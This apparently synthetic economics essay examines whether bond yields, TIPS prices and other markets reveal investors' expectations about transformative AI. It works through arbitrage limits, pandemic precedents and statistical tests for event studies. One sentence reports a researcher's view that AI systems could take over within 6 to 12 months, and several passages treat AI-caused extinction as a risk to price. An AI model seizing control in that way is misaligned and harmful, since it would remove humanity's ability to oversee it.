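The figures in the last two rows are so high because the yearly chance of transformative AI, whether harmful or beneficial, is assumed to stay the same after the date given. That makes transformative AI 88% or 98% likely within thirty years. An investor who thought it had a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 and no chance of arriving later would add at most 2.3 percentage points to the yield.

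Large sums move in and out of Treasury bonds every day, so investors don't all have to agree for prices to change. Chow and colleagues also point out that some wealthy investors had clearly considered advanced AI by 2023. The fund manager Cathie Wood expected it within 6 to 12 years and thought it could raise growth to 30–50% a year. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank had raised $100 billion for a fund on the premise that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. But both were known for buying shares in technology companies, which doesn't push bond yields up directly.

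### Betting on higher real rates

The simplest bet is to short long-term inflation-linked bonds, which means selling borrowed bonds and buying them back later. Suppose an investor shorts $100,000 of bonds that yield 3% and make a single payment in twenty years.

| Yield moves from 3% to | Change in bond price | Her gain or loss before costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +22% | −$22,000 |
| 4% | −18% | +$18,000 |
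| 6% | −44% | +$44,000 |

(Chow and colleagues put the loss on a similar bond at 60% for a three-point rise. They multiplied the duration by the change in yield, which is accurate only for small changes.)

Betting early is expensive because the investor owes the bonds' owner whatever the bonds earn, here 3% a year after inflation, plus a fee of perhaps 1%. If the cash from the sale earns her 1% after inflation, the bet costs her about $3,000 a year. If yields take six years to rise by one point, these costs will use up her entire gain.

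Suppose the investor is prepared to wait five years for a three-point rise. She makes $29,000 if it comes at the end of that time and loses $15,000 if it doesn't, so she needs the chance of the rise to be better than about one in three. Even if she is sure that AI will transform the world in ten years, she needs other investors to become convinced of it within five.

If extinction comes first, she never collects. The $15,000 no longer matters to her then, but while she was alive she could have spent the money she had to leave with her broker as security. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, a reply to the 2023 essay, mainly objects that a bet on early AI ties up money until its owner is either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters to her. (EMH stands for "efficient market hypothesis".) An investor who expects AI soon will therefore spend more instead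 of betting, and no individual can spend enough to affect interest rates.

Chow and colleagues also propose borrowing money and spending it now, for example on AI safety research. This works even if nobody else ever changes their mind. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year, and expects the same income if she survives, should want to borrow at any interest rate below 100%, since she has only a 50% chance of having to repay. But lenders are hard to find. One reader of the essay objected that nobody offers large unsecured loans with most of the money due after fifteen years or more, because most people who wanted such a loan would default.

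### Why investors might not make the bet

Many commenters, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued with Chow and colleagues about their essay, *AGI and the EMH*. One thought that traders had no estimate of when transformative AI would come, so prices could not reflect one. A trader of government bonds at a large hedge fund said that nobody in that market was discussing a huge AI-driven rise in growth. The trader added that yields rarely reflect events more than a year or two away, even those with known dates, because a war or a pandemic could ruin a bet on them in the meantime.

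This can't be true of everything that affects yields. Real yields have moved with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years, so they seem to reflect at least ordinary changes in the long-run outlook. The trader also argued that AI would not increase borrowing much because software needs little investment, but technology companies have since borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars to build data centres.

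The trader also expected the Federal Reserve to resist a rise in long-term yields. If speculation about a boom ten years away pushed yields up today, house building and borrowing would fall, and the Fed would respond by cutting its policy rate and buying bonds. That could easily delay the investor's profit for years. The Fed's response would stop working once the boom had started, because low rates would then cause inflation.

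The best-known theory of why informed investors fail to correct prices is older than this debate. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, study specialists who understand a market but invest other people's money. Their clients can't follow the strategy and judge it by its results. After a loss, they can't tell bad luck from bad judgement, so it is reasonable for them to withdraw money, even though the bet may now be more attractive than before. If a fund starts with F dollars and loses L, it has

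F − aL

left to invest, where a measures how strongly clients react. If a = 1, they leave their remaining money in the fund. If a is above 1, they take some out.

Suppose a fund with $100 million has sold short $100 million of the twenty-year bonds above, and yields fall from 3% to 2%. The fund loses $22 million. With a = 2, clients withdraw another $22 million, which leaves $56 million to support a bet that has grown to $122 million. To return to its original level of risk, the fund has to buy back more than half of the bonds, which pushes their price further above what its managers believe is right. Managers who foresee this will bet less from the start.

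Shleifer and Vishny note that professional traders like bond markets because they can work out what a bond is worth and realise a profit quickly. This gives Chow and colleagues only limited support, because it applies mainly to the prices of bonds relative to each other. If a 29-year Treasury bond yields 3.0% and a 30-year one yields 3.3%, a trader can sell the first, buy the second and profit when the gap closes, whatever happens to interest rates in general. A trader who thinks both bonds should yield 6% has no such trade. The Treasury market's high liquidity is good evidence that its prices are consistent with one another, but weaker evidence that their overall level is right.

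Shleifer and Vishny expect specialists to avoid bets that are good in the long run but unreliable over a year or two. Their example is buying shares that are cheap relative to the company's assets. This strategy had beaten the S&P 500 only about 60% of the time over one year, but much more often over five. The bet on higher real rates looks similar. Suppose a fund manager correctly expects yields to drift up by 0.3 percentage points a year for ten years, while other news moves them up or down by about one point a year. On a bond with a duration of twenty years, she gains 6% a year on average and pays 3% in costs, but her result varies by about 20% from year to year. She has a 56% chance of being ahead after one year and a 68% chance after ten, which is longer than most clients would wait.

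Most of the large owners of long-term bonds have no reason to investigate the question. A commenter on the 2023 essay wrote that it would be very surprising, and possibly illegal, for a pension fund to ignore payments due after 2045 because the world will probably have ended by then. A commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's companion essay, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, similarly argued that clients pay analysts to find shares that will rise, but nobody pays them to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide whether to spend their savings.

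Even investors who expect transformative AI soon may prefer other investments to betting on higher bond yields. Chow and colleagues calculated that a fund designed to gain three times what long-term Treasury bonds lose would return 162% if yields rose by three percentage points. One commenter replied that if the rise took ten years, the return would be only about 10% a year, no better than an ordinary share fund had recently earned. Investors who expect an AI boom can buy shares in AI companies instead, and their beliefs may then hardly affect yields.

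### Can the bet pay before AI arrives?

Chow and colleagues answer that their critics' argument would rule out every bet against a wrong price, because such bets pay only when other people recognise the mistake. Yet investors make them all the time. Someone who fears extinction can still profit if the fear spreads while there is time to spend the money.

Yudkowsky thinks extinction is different because investors may never recognise that it is coming. A trader who foresees a bad harvest can profit once everyone sees the empty fields. To profit from foreseeing extinction by AI, a trader would need everyone to agree that they were about to die, well before they did, and Yudkowsky considers that very unlikely. An asteroid would be easier to bet on, since astronomers could convince the public years ahead. On this view, today's yields reflect a forecast of what investors will believe in a few years,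 so they could be low either because investors expect to survive or because they expect the danger to go unrecognised.

His argument requires a sudden catastrophe. Another commenter thought it more likely that faster growth, or smaller disasters such as AI-assisted terrorism, would come first and raise interest rates while people could still trade. The point about growth is more convincing, because smaller disasters could also lower rates by making people save more. Low yields are therefore better evidence against a gradual transformation than against a sudden one.

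In theory, investors' short horizons need not stop markets from pricing a distant transformation. Suppose investors will all recognise in 2036 that transformative AI is close, and long-term yields will then rise by three percentage points. In 2034, a fund manager who never holds a bet for more than two years would bet on that rise, which would push yields up that year. Another manager could foresee this and bet in 2032, and so on back to 2026, without anyone having to hold a bet for ten years.

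But each manager has to trust the next one to act. If each of the five links has an 80% chance of holding, all five hold only about a third of the time, and today's yields would rise by about one point instead of three. The cost of holding the bet would shrink the rise further. So prices can reflect an event far beyond any trader's horizon, but only weakly unless traders trust one another's foresight.

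### Inefficient or merely uninformative

One commenter believed that bond traders haven't thought about transformative AI, and concluded that bond prices contain no information about it. Another replied that it doesn't matter whether traders rejected the idea or never considered it. If transformative AI is coming soon, they are missing a chance to profit either way, and large mistakes of this kind should be rare.

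The two sides use different standards of efficiency. If efficient prices must reflect all public information, a market is inefficient when it ignores public arguments about AI that are good enough to change the price. If efficiency means only that nobody can reliably profit from a mistake, the same market may be efficient, because betting against its prices is so slow and risky. A commenter who made money trading on the pandemic in 2020 described bets on extinction as an inefficiency that is hard to exploit. Evidence that traders can't beat the market therefore doesn't show that its prices reflect a considered forecast of AI.

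How much to learn from a low yield depends on how likely investors are to have considered whether transformative AI is coming. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance of transformative AI within ten years. She also believes that if investors have studied the question, yields will be low 90% of the time when it isn't coming and 10% of the time when it is. If they haven't, yields will be low either way. The table shows what she should believe after seeing a low yield.

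| Chance that investors have studied the question | Her revised estimate of transformative AI within ten years |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 25% | 35% |
| 0% | 40% |

Market efficiency is hard to test directly. Chow and colleagues cite the economist Eugene Fama's 1970 point that a researcher needs a theory of what a price should be to show that it is wrong, so an apparent pricing error may instead be an error in the theory. For example, a low yield during rapid AI progress could mean that investors are ignoring AI or that the Ramsey rule describes them badly.

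### What prices showed before earlier shocks

Share prices have sometimes reflected facts that weren't yet public. After hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen by 461%, while shares in producers of other metals the bomb might have used were flat. He correctly inferred that the bomb used lithium. Chow and colleagues also mention the space shuttle Challenger. After it exploded, investors seem to have identified the responsible company before any official finding.

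In both cases, though, the answer already existed, and some people probably knew it or had good clues. Their trades could bring that knowledge into prices. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so there is much less knowledge for prices to reflect.

The pandemic is a closer comparison because investors had to judge something that hadn't happened yet. On 26 January 2020, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that people should worry about the new coronavirus. The S&P 500 still reached a record on 19 February, then fell 34% in under five weeks. Yudkowsky and others regard this delay of more than three weeks as a clear market failure, and some people who saw the danger earlier made large profits.

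Investors' timing can also be defended. One commenter found that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new infections, so shares began to fall just as the evidence of international spread became strong. Fewer people were worried early on than is now remembered. In a forecasting tournament in mid-January, only one participant thought it more likely than not that the virus would kill 10,000 people. Investors were probably late, but only by weeks. That delay would hardly matter for a transformation twenty years away, but it could matter a lot if AI went from impressive to dangerous within a few months.

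Foreseeing the pandemic also wasn't enough to predict prices for long. Shares fell sharply and recovered even faster after the Federal Reserve stepped in, and then inflation soared. Someone who bet against shares in February 2020 and kept the bet until early 2023 would have lost money, because by then the S&P 500 was about 20% higher. Because nobody foresaw this sequence, Yudkowsky doubts that economists can predict how real interest rates will respond to an event as strange as transformative AI.

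Some traders saw the 2008 financial crisis coming and made fortunes, but they didn't have enough money to move the market as a whole, so prices didn't reflect what they knew. None of these episodes tests whether markets can foresee events decades ahead. Chow and colleagues list such tests among the research they would like to see.

### Investors and forecasters in late 2026

If the 2023 argument holds, the ten-year TIPS yield of 2.90% in November sets an upper limit on the probability investors assign to a transformation. If the yield would have been zero without AI, the full 2.9 points would be consistent with a 25% chance of extinction within ten years, or a one in three chance that growth will jump to 30% in 2030 (with γ = 1). If the yield would have been 1.5% without AI, these probabilities fall to 13% and 17%.

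Many forecasters give much higher chances of very capable AI. The AI Futures Project's November update, by Lifland and colleagues, gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all office work better than top experts will arrive before 2028, unless companies or governments deliberately slow its development. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is somewhat more cautious, putting the chance of an AI that can replace human AI researchers in 2027 at a little under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, but also reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. By contrast, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, and the economists in the older survey expected human-level AI only after 2070.

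These forecasts concern AI's capabilities, while the yield reflects expectations about the consequences. Suppose an investor accepts a 50% chance that AI will outperform all experts before 2028, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that this will lead to extinction or 30% growth by 2036. The combined chance is 25%, which is just about consistent with the November yield. If she thinks such consequences are 90% likely, the combined chance is 45%, and the yield is far too low. The yield therefore conflicts with the views of people who expect both extremely capable AI and rapid consequences. Bondholders might also expect a deliberate slowdown, which the AI Futures Project's forecast excludes.

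The forecasters' own dates have moved a long way this year. In spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they had changed their dates only slightly and felt more confident in them. The largest revision came less than three months later. Investors who declined to adopt the August dates were not obviously unreasonable. But all three revisions moved the dates earlier, and forecasters who are repeatedly surprised in one direction may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress.

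Bond investors showed little sign of adopting the new forecast. At the TIPS auction nine days after the November update, the ten-year yield was only about 0.1 percentage points above its October average. We would expect this whether investors had dismissed the forecast or had never heard of it. They might even accept it without demanding higher yields. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution, Maresca concludes from his 2026 model that economists should be cautious about using long-term yields to infer what investors expect from AI.

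Agreement among people who study AI risk is also hard to interpret. The economist Philip Trammell has described how it can arise even if the arguments would persuade few people. Suppose 1,000 people hear the first of three arguments, each argument convinces a fifth of its audience, and only those convinced go on to the next. Eight people remain after the third. All eight believe the conclusion and know the arguments thoroughly, but most of the original thousand would have rejected the conclusion even if they had heard all three. Something similar may happen among bond traders. Those who become convinced that AI will soon cause a catastrophe may leave to work on preventing it or to enjoy the time that remains, and the traders who weren't convinced would then set bond prices.

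## Tests that could tell the explanations apart

Bond yields could be low because traders have dismissed transformative AI, or because they expect it but doubt that they will share in the gains. To find out which explanation is right, economists have to look at other prices or at non-price evidence.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how prices should move when investors hear one kind of news and nothing else changes. A zero means no change. A question mark means the direction depends on something else, such as how the central bank responds or how willing people are to shift consumption between years.

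| News of | Long-term real yields | Breakeven inflation | US default swaps | Share prices | Equity premium | Real yields abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher expected growth | Up | ? | ? | ? | 0 | Up |
| Greater extinction risk | Up | 0 | 0 | Down | 0 | Up |
| Greater uncertainty about growth | Down | ? | ? | ? | Up | Down |
| Wealth shifting to AI owners | Down | ? | ? | AI shares up relative to others | ? | Down |
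| A saving glut | Down after the boom | ? | ? | Up | ? | Down after the boom |
| Safer public debt | Down | Down | Down | ? | Up if measured against Treasury yields | Down most where debt is high |
| Investment demand | Up | ? | ? | ? | ? | Up |

Breakeven inflation and default swap prices are mainly useful for testing two of the explanations. Extinction risk should leave both measures unchanged, and safer public debt should lower them.

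It is unclear how wealth shifting to AI owners would affect the equity premium. The premium widens in Maresca's 2026 model but should narrow in Chen's, where shares serve as insurance.

A change in the equity premium also takes a long time to detect from past returns. If yearly share returns have a standard deviation of 17%, economists would need about 250 years of data to detect a rise of three percentage points, the largest in Wachter and Wachter's calculation. They would need about twelve years of data to detect a rise of 14 points, as in Maresca's model.

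Real yields fell around the AI releases that encouraged forecasters, while default swaps hardly moved. The lack of movement in swaps is some evidence against the explanation that public debt became safer, and Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of greater uncertainty. A shift of wealth and a saving glut are the remaining explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields. But yields would also have fallen if investors had come to expect the reverse of changes in the table, such as slower growth, a lower risk of extinction or less investment.

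### Pairs that no listed asset can separate

Extinction and near-total abundance have the same effect on bonds. Shares don't help much in telling them apart, because people would have no use for dividends if they were dead or already had all they wanted. Extinction risk (λ) is also hard to tell from ordinary impatience (ρ), since both enter the interest rate in the same way.

A shift of wealth to AI owners and a saving glut both lower long-term yields, and both can make AI shares expensive. Bond prices alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because they don't show who is buying. The buyers are workers who fear for their wages in the first case, and rich people with more money than they want to spend in the second.

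Higher expected growth and investment demand are hard to separate because companies usually borrow to invest when they expect growth. Forward yields a decade ahead may help a little, since lasting growth should raise them but a short building boom should not.

Chen's model provides a partial test of whether people buy AI shares as insurance. In the model, most of the price gap between AI shares and other shares would disappear if households could buy stakes in the private AI companies that stand to gain most. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made this possible for one company. If the insurance motive is strong, AI shares that are already listed should lose some of their premium as more such companies list. But their prices should also fall if investors sell them to pay for the new shares.

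### How many releases an event study needs

An event study has to detect a small movement among large ones. In YCharts' *10 Year Treasury Inflation-Indexed Security Rate*, the standard deviation of daily changes was 4.5 basis points over 50 trading days from May to July 2024, during the period that the event studies examined. In YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*, it was 3.9 basis points over 50 days from April to July 2026.

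If each day's change is independent of the last, the standard deviation over D trading days is the daily figure, s, multiplied by √D. With s = 4.5, that is 25 basis points over 30 days and 35 over 60. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average move of 10 basis points at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs

n = (2.8 × s × √D / 10)²

releases. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80%.)

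| Source of daily volatility | s, basis points | Releases needed, 30 days | Releases needed, 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year real yield, 2026 | 3.9 | 36 | 72 |
| Ten-year real yield, 2024 | 4.5 | 48 | 96 |
| Options on Treasury bonds, May 2026 | 5.4 | 69 | 138 |

The last row is a cross-check converted from the MOVE index, which measures how much traders expect Treasury yields to vary. The index stood at 86 in the New York Fed's *TMPG Chart Pack 051926* (2026). It covers ordinary Treasury bonds, whose yields also respond to expected inflation.

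These numbers assume that the windows don't overlap. A year has about 252 trading days, so 48 separate windows of 30 days take nearly six years, and 96 windows of 60 days take 23 years. Only about 26 of the shorter windows or 13 of the longer ones fit between the launch of ChatGPT and the end of 2025. At 2024 volatility, the 26 shorter windows give a 54% chance of detecting a real move of 10 basis points, and the 13 longer ones give an 18% chance. The event studies fit in more windows by letting them overlap.

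Statistically significant estimates from small samples also tend to be too large. With 13 windows, an estimate has to reach about 19 basis points to be significant. If the true effect is 10 basis points, every significant estimate will be nearly twice the true effect or more.

Comparing two groups of releases requires even more data. A researcher needs 96 independent releases in each group to detect a difference of 10 basis points over 30 days. Björkegren found a difference of 16.4 basis points in thirty-year TIPS yields between open and closed models. If those yields are as volatile as ten-year ones, he would have needed about 36 releases in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably, but he had 23 and 24.

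Much of the noise comes from events unrelated to AI. In 2024, the ten-year Treasury yield's daily range averaged more than 15 basis points on days with an inflation report and about 14 on days with a jobs report, according to CME Group's *Key Macroeconomic Events Create Profitable Yield Futures Trading Opportunities*. Any six-week window contains at least one of each report.

Larger shocks are rarer but distort a study's average more. According to CME Group's *Why Are Investors Divided Over the Path of Treasury Yields*, the ten-year yield rose from 3.94% to 4.43% in the month after the Iran war began in February 2026. In a study of 17 releases, one window containing such a month would shift the average by about 3 basis points. Yields can also move sharply in an ordinary week. The average yield on TIPS with more than ten years to run rose by 11 basis points in the two trading days to 2 December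 2026, according to FRED's *Treasury Long-Term Average (Over 10 Years), Inflation-Indexed*.

The researcher would also need to subtract any trend in yields. FRED's monthly ten-year real yield rose from 2.18% in June 2026 to 2.78% in October, or about 21 basis points per 30 trading days. Without that correction, a release in those months would seem to have raised yields by twice the effect in question.

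Shorter windows are the obvious remedy. Over three days, about five releases would be enough to detect a move of 10 basis points. Lustig, Kung and Paron report that ordinary ten-year yields fell by 6.6 basis points in a three-day window around 17 releases, which is most of the 9-point fall they report over fifteen days. Researchers could shorten the window further by using prices from within the day. The U.S. Treasury's daily real yields come from indicative quotes, not actual trades, according to its *Resource Center*. Beechey and Wright used prices from within the day to study economic announcements in *The High-Frequency Impact of News on Long-Term Yields and Forward Rates*, and could separate the effects on real rates and on inflation compensation far more precisely than with daily data.

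An inflation report comes out at a fixed minute and contains a definite figure, whereas investors may hear about an AI model weeks before its release and take weeks afterwards to work out what it can do. Measuring market reactions over a short window therefore works best for releases that nobody expected.

### Dates registered in advance

Before the data exist, researchers could publish which companies they will study, what counts as a release, and the window, bond and predicted direction they will use. This would remove any suspicion that they had picked dates to fit the result. Committing to a direction also makes the test more powerful, so it would need 38 releases instead of 48.

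Researchers could also collect forecasts of each model's test scores before its release. If AI news moves yields, the largest surprises should move them most. This would be better than classifying releases by what forecasters did afterwards, because something else may have influenced both the forecasters and the bond market.

The main obstacle is that a year has room for only eight separate windows of 30 trading days. AI companies released 16 of the models in Andrews and Farboodi's sample in 2025 alone, so some of the windows around those releases overlap.

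### Asking investors what they believe

A survey can separate explanations that prices can't. Suppose three people each buy a thirty-year bond at the same price. One expects ordinary growth. Another expects total output to grow by 10% a year but her own income to stagnate. The third expects to become rich from AI shares and wants somewhere to put the money. They would give different answers if asked how fast they expect the economy and their own consumption to grow.

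Trading records provide only weak evidence about such differences. Andrews and Farboodi found that investors traded no more Treasury bonds than usual around AI releases. If the releases had divided investors into believers and sceptics, one might expect more trading, but perhaps neither group changed its mind.

Researchers would have to link the survey to account records, because people don't always do what they say. The closest precedents are the surveys by Heimer and colleagues on survival and by Russett and Slemrod on nuclear war. Gloomy people might save less for other reasons, so researchers could show a random half of the participants a set of expert AI forecasts and check whether this changed their saving, as in the Malawi study that corrected beliefs about life expectancy.

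Such a study would need about 6,300 people in each half to detect a fall in saving of one percentage point of income caused by the forecasts, if saving rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. Surveying the right people would be harder, because central banks and pension funds own many of the long-term bonds.

### Comparing countries

If AI makes public debt safer, yields should fall most in countries with large debts and taxes that respond strongly to growth. They should fall less where the government, unlike the American one, raises tax thresholds in line with wages. If bond buyers fear for their wages, yields should fall most where AI threatens many jobs and the state offers workers little protection.

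Comparing countries also removes some of the noise, because much economic news moves yields everywhere. If daily changes in two countries' yields have a correlation of 0.7, the gap between the yields is less volatile than either one. A researcher then needs 29 releases to detect a 10-point change in the gap over 30 days, compared with 48 for the same change in a single yield. However, the gap will usually move less than the yields do. If it moves by only 5 points, the researcher needs 115 releases.

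The method cannot measure anything that affects all countries equally, including extinction risk and faster growth worldwide. It is also unreliable when there are few countries to compare, as with Slemrod's estimate of the effect of nuclear fear on saving. Researchers have already tried exchange rates as a rough substitute. Andrews and Farboodi found small, mostly insignificant falls in the dollar around AI releases. Björkegren found that the dollar moved in opposite directions around the releases of open and closed models.

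### Options and growth-linked bonds

An option's price can show whether investors see a small chance of an extreme outcome. Suppose the ten-year real yield is 2.9% and an option pays $100 if the yield is above 8% in two years. At 2024's volatility, a rise that large would be a five-standard-deviation move, so the option should be almost worthless. But if investors see a 3% chance that AI will push the yield above 8% by then, the option is worth about $3. The same belief adds only about 10 basis points to today's ten-year yield, too little to distinguish from noise.

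Fleckenstein (2013) describes a similar method, developed with Francis Longstaff and Hanno Lustig. They used the prices of inflation swaps and options to calculate the market-implied probability of deflation over periods of up to 30 years. Investors paid a premium for protection against deflation similar to that for catastrophe insurance, but only a small premium for protection against very high inflation. Forecasters who infer probabilities from option prices therefore have to correct for a premium that differs from one extreme outcome to another, and they have no history from which to estimate the premium for an AI boom.

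The other obstacle is that options on ordinary Treasury bonds would also pay out if inflation soared or investors lost confidence in the government. Björkegren looked at the VIX, an index of expected share price volatility calculated from option prices. It may have risen around open-weight releases relative to closed ones, but his results were too noisy for him to be confident.

A bond whose payment grows with GDP would help show whether investors expect rapid growth or extinction. Suppose investors come to believe there is a 20% chance that the economy will be five times as large when the bond matures and an 80% chance that it will be the same size. Fivefold growth takes about six years at 30% a year. The table compares this case with a 20% chance of extinction.

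| | Ordinary safe bond | Growth-linked bond |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of a boom, γ = 1 | −16% | 0% |
| 20% chance of a boom, γ = 2 | −19% | −16% |
| 20% chance of extinction | −20% | −20% |

With γ = 1, the extra payment in a boom exactly offsets the lower value of each dollar, but with γ = 2 it offsets little of that loss, and the two prospects look nearly alike again. A simple bet that paid $100 in a boom would have the same weakness. With γ = 1, investors who saw a 20% chance of a boom would pay only $4 for the bet, because they would win the money when they needed it least.

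Argentina and Greece have issued securities tied to GDP, but they did so while restructuring their debt, so the securities' prices depended heavily on the risk that the government wouldn't pay. A test of beliefs about AI would need a safer issuer and a rule for handling revisions to GDP.

### Forecasts that depend on AI milestones

Forecasters could answer the same question twice, once assuming that AI reaches some milestone and once assuming that it doesn't. Suppose they expect a ten-year real yield of 4.5% in 2030 if AI can do all office work by 2028, and 3% if it can't. An AI release that makes the milestone five percentage points more likely should then raise their expected yield by 7.5 basis points. Economists could compare this with the actual change in bond yields. If yields fell, either bond investors learned something different from the release or they disagree with the forecasters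 about how AI affects interest rates.

The answers would not show that the milestone causes the higher yield. AI is more likely to reach the milestone if companies invest heavily, and heavy investment raises yields whether or not AI reaches it.

Finding enough forecasters is also difficult. Metaculus already has a question on when world output will first grow by more than 30% in a year, but only 144 people had answered it by June 2026. A question on how long superintelligence would take to follow an early form of general AI had 344 forecasters. Andrews and Farboodi considered both numbers too small and relied on questions with many more participants.

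### Why extinction risk is the hardest to test

Most dangers have a price because people will pay for protection from them. Homeowners buy fire insurance, and investors who fear a crash buy options that pay if shares fall. No such contract can pay out after extinction, so extinction risk can only lower the prices of other things. A change in impatience or expected growth could also lower those prices.

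Economists therefore have to look at how people behave. Someone who fears her own death has reason to save less for retirement and buy more life insurance for her family. If she expects everyone to die, she has less reason to save or to buy insurance. But she might also stop doing both if she expected AI to provide for everyone.

Health habits could distinguish those two beliefs. Someone who expects abundance in twenty years has a strong reason to stay alive until then, even though she needs little money for that future, while someone who expects extinction has less reason to quit smoking. But people are slow to change such habits even when the danger is familiar, which weakens the test.

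The prices of land and other long-lived assets may also help distinguish the explanations. If rents grow as fast as the economy and γ = 1, faster growth does not change the ratio of land's price to its rent, but extinction risk lowers it. With ρ = 3%, land costs 33 times its yearly rent with no extinction risk, and 25 times with a risk of 1% a year. This comparison fails if AI makes land scarcer relative to everything else, because rents would then grow faster than the economy.

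Event studies could use news about AI safety instead of news about new models. News of a method that made advanced AI much easier to control, but no more capable, should lower real yields if investors had feared extinction. Researchers would have trouble isolating this effect, because companies might deploy safer AI sooner, which would raise expected growth.

The remaining option is to ask people directly. Forecasting sites normally reward accuracy, but nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction, and those who dismiss the risk will look right as long as anyone is alive to check. Researchers can instead reward participants for predicting what other well-informed people will answer. This gives participants a reason to think carefully, but also a reason to repeat the prevailing opinion.
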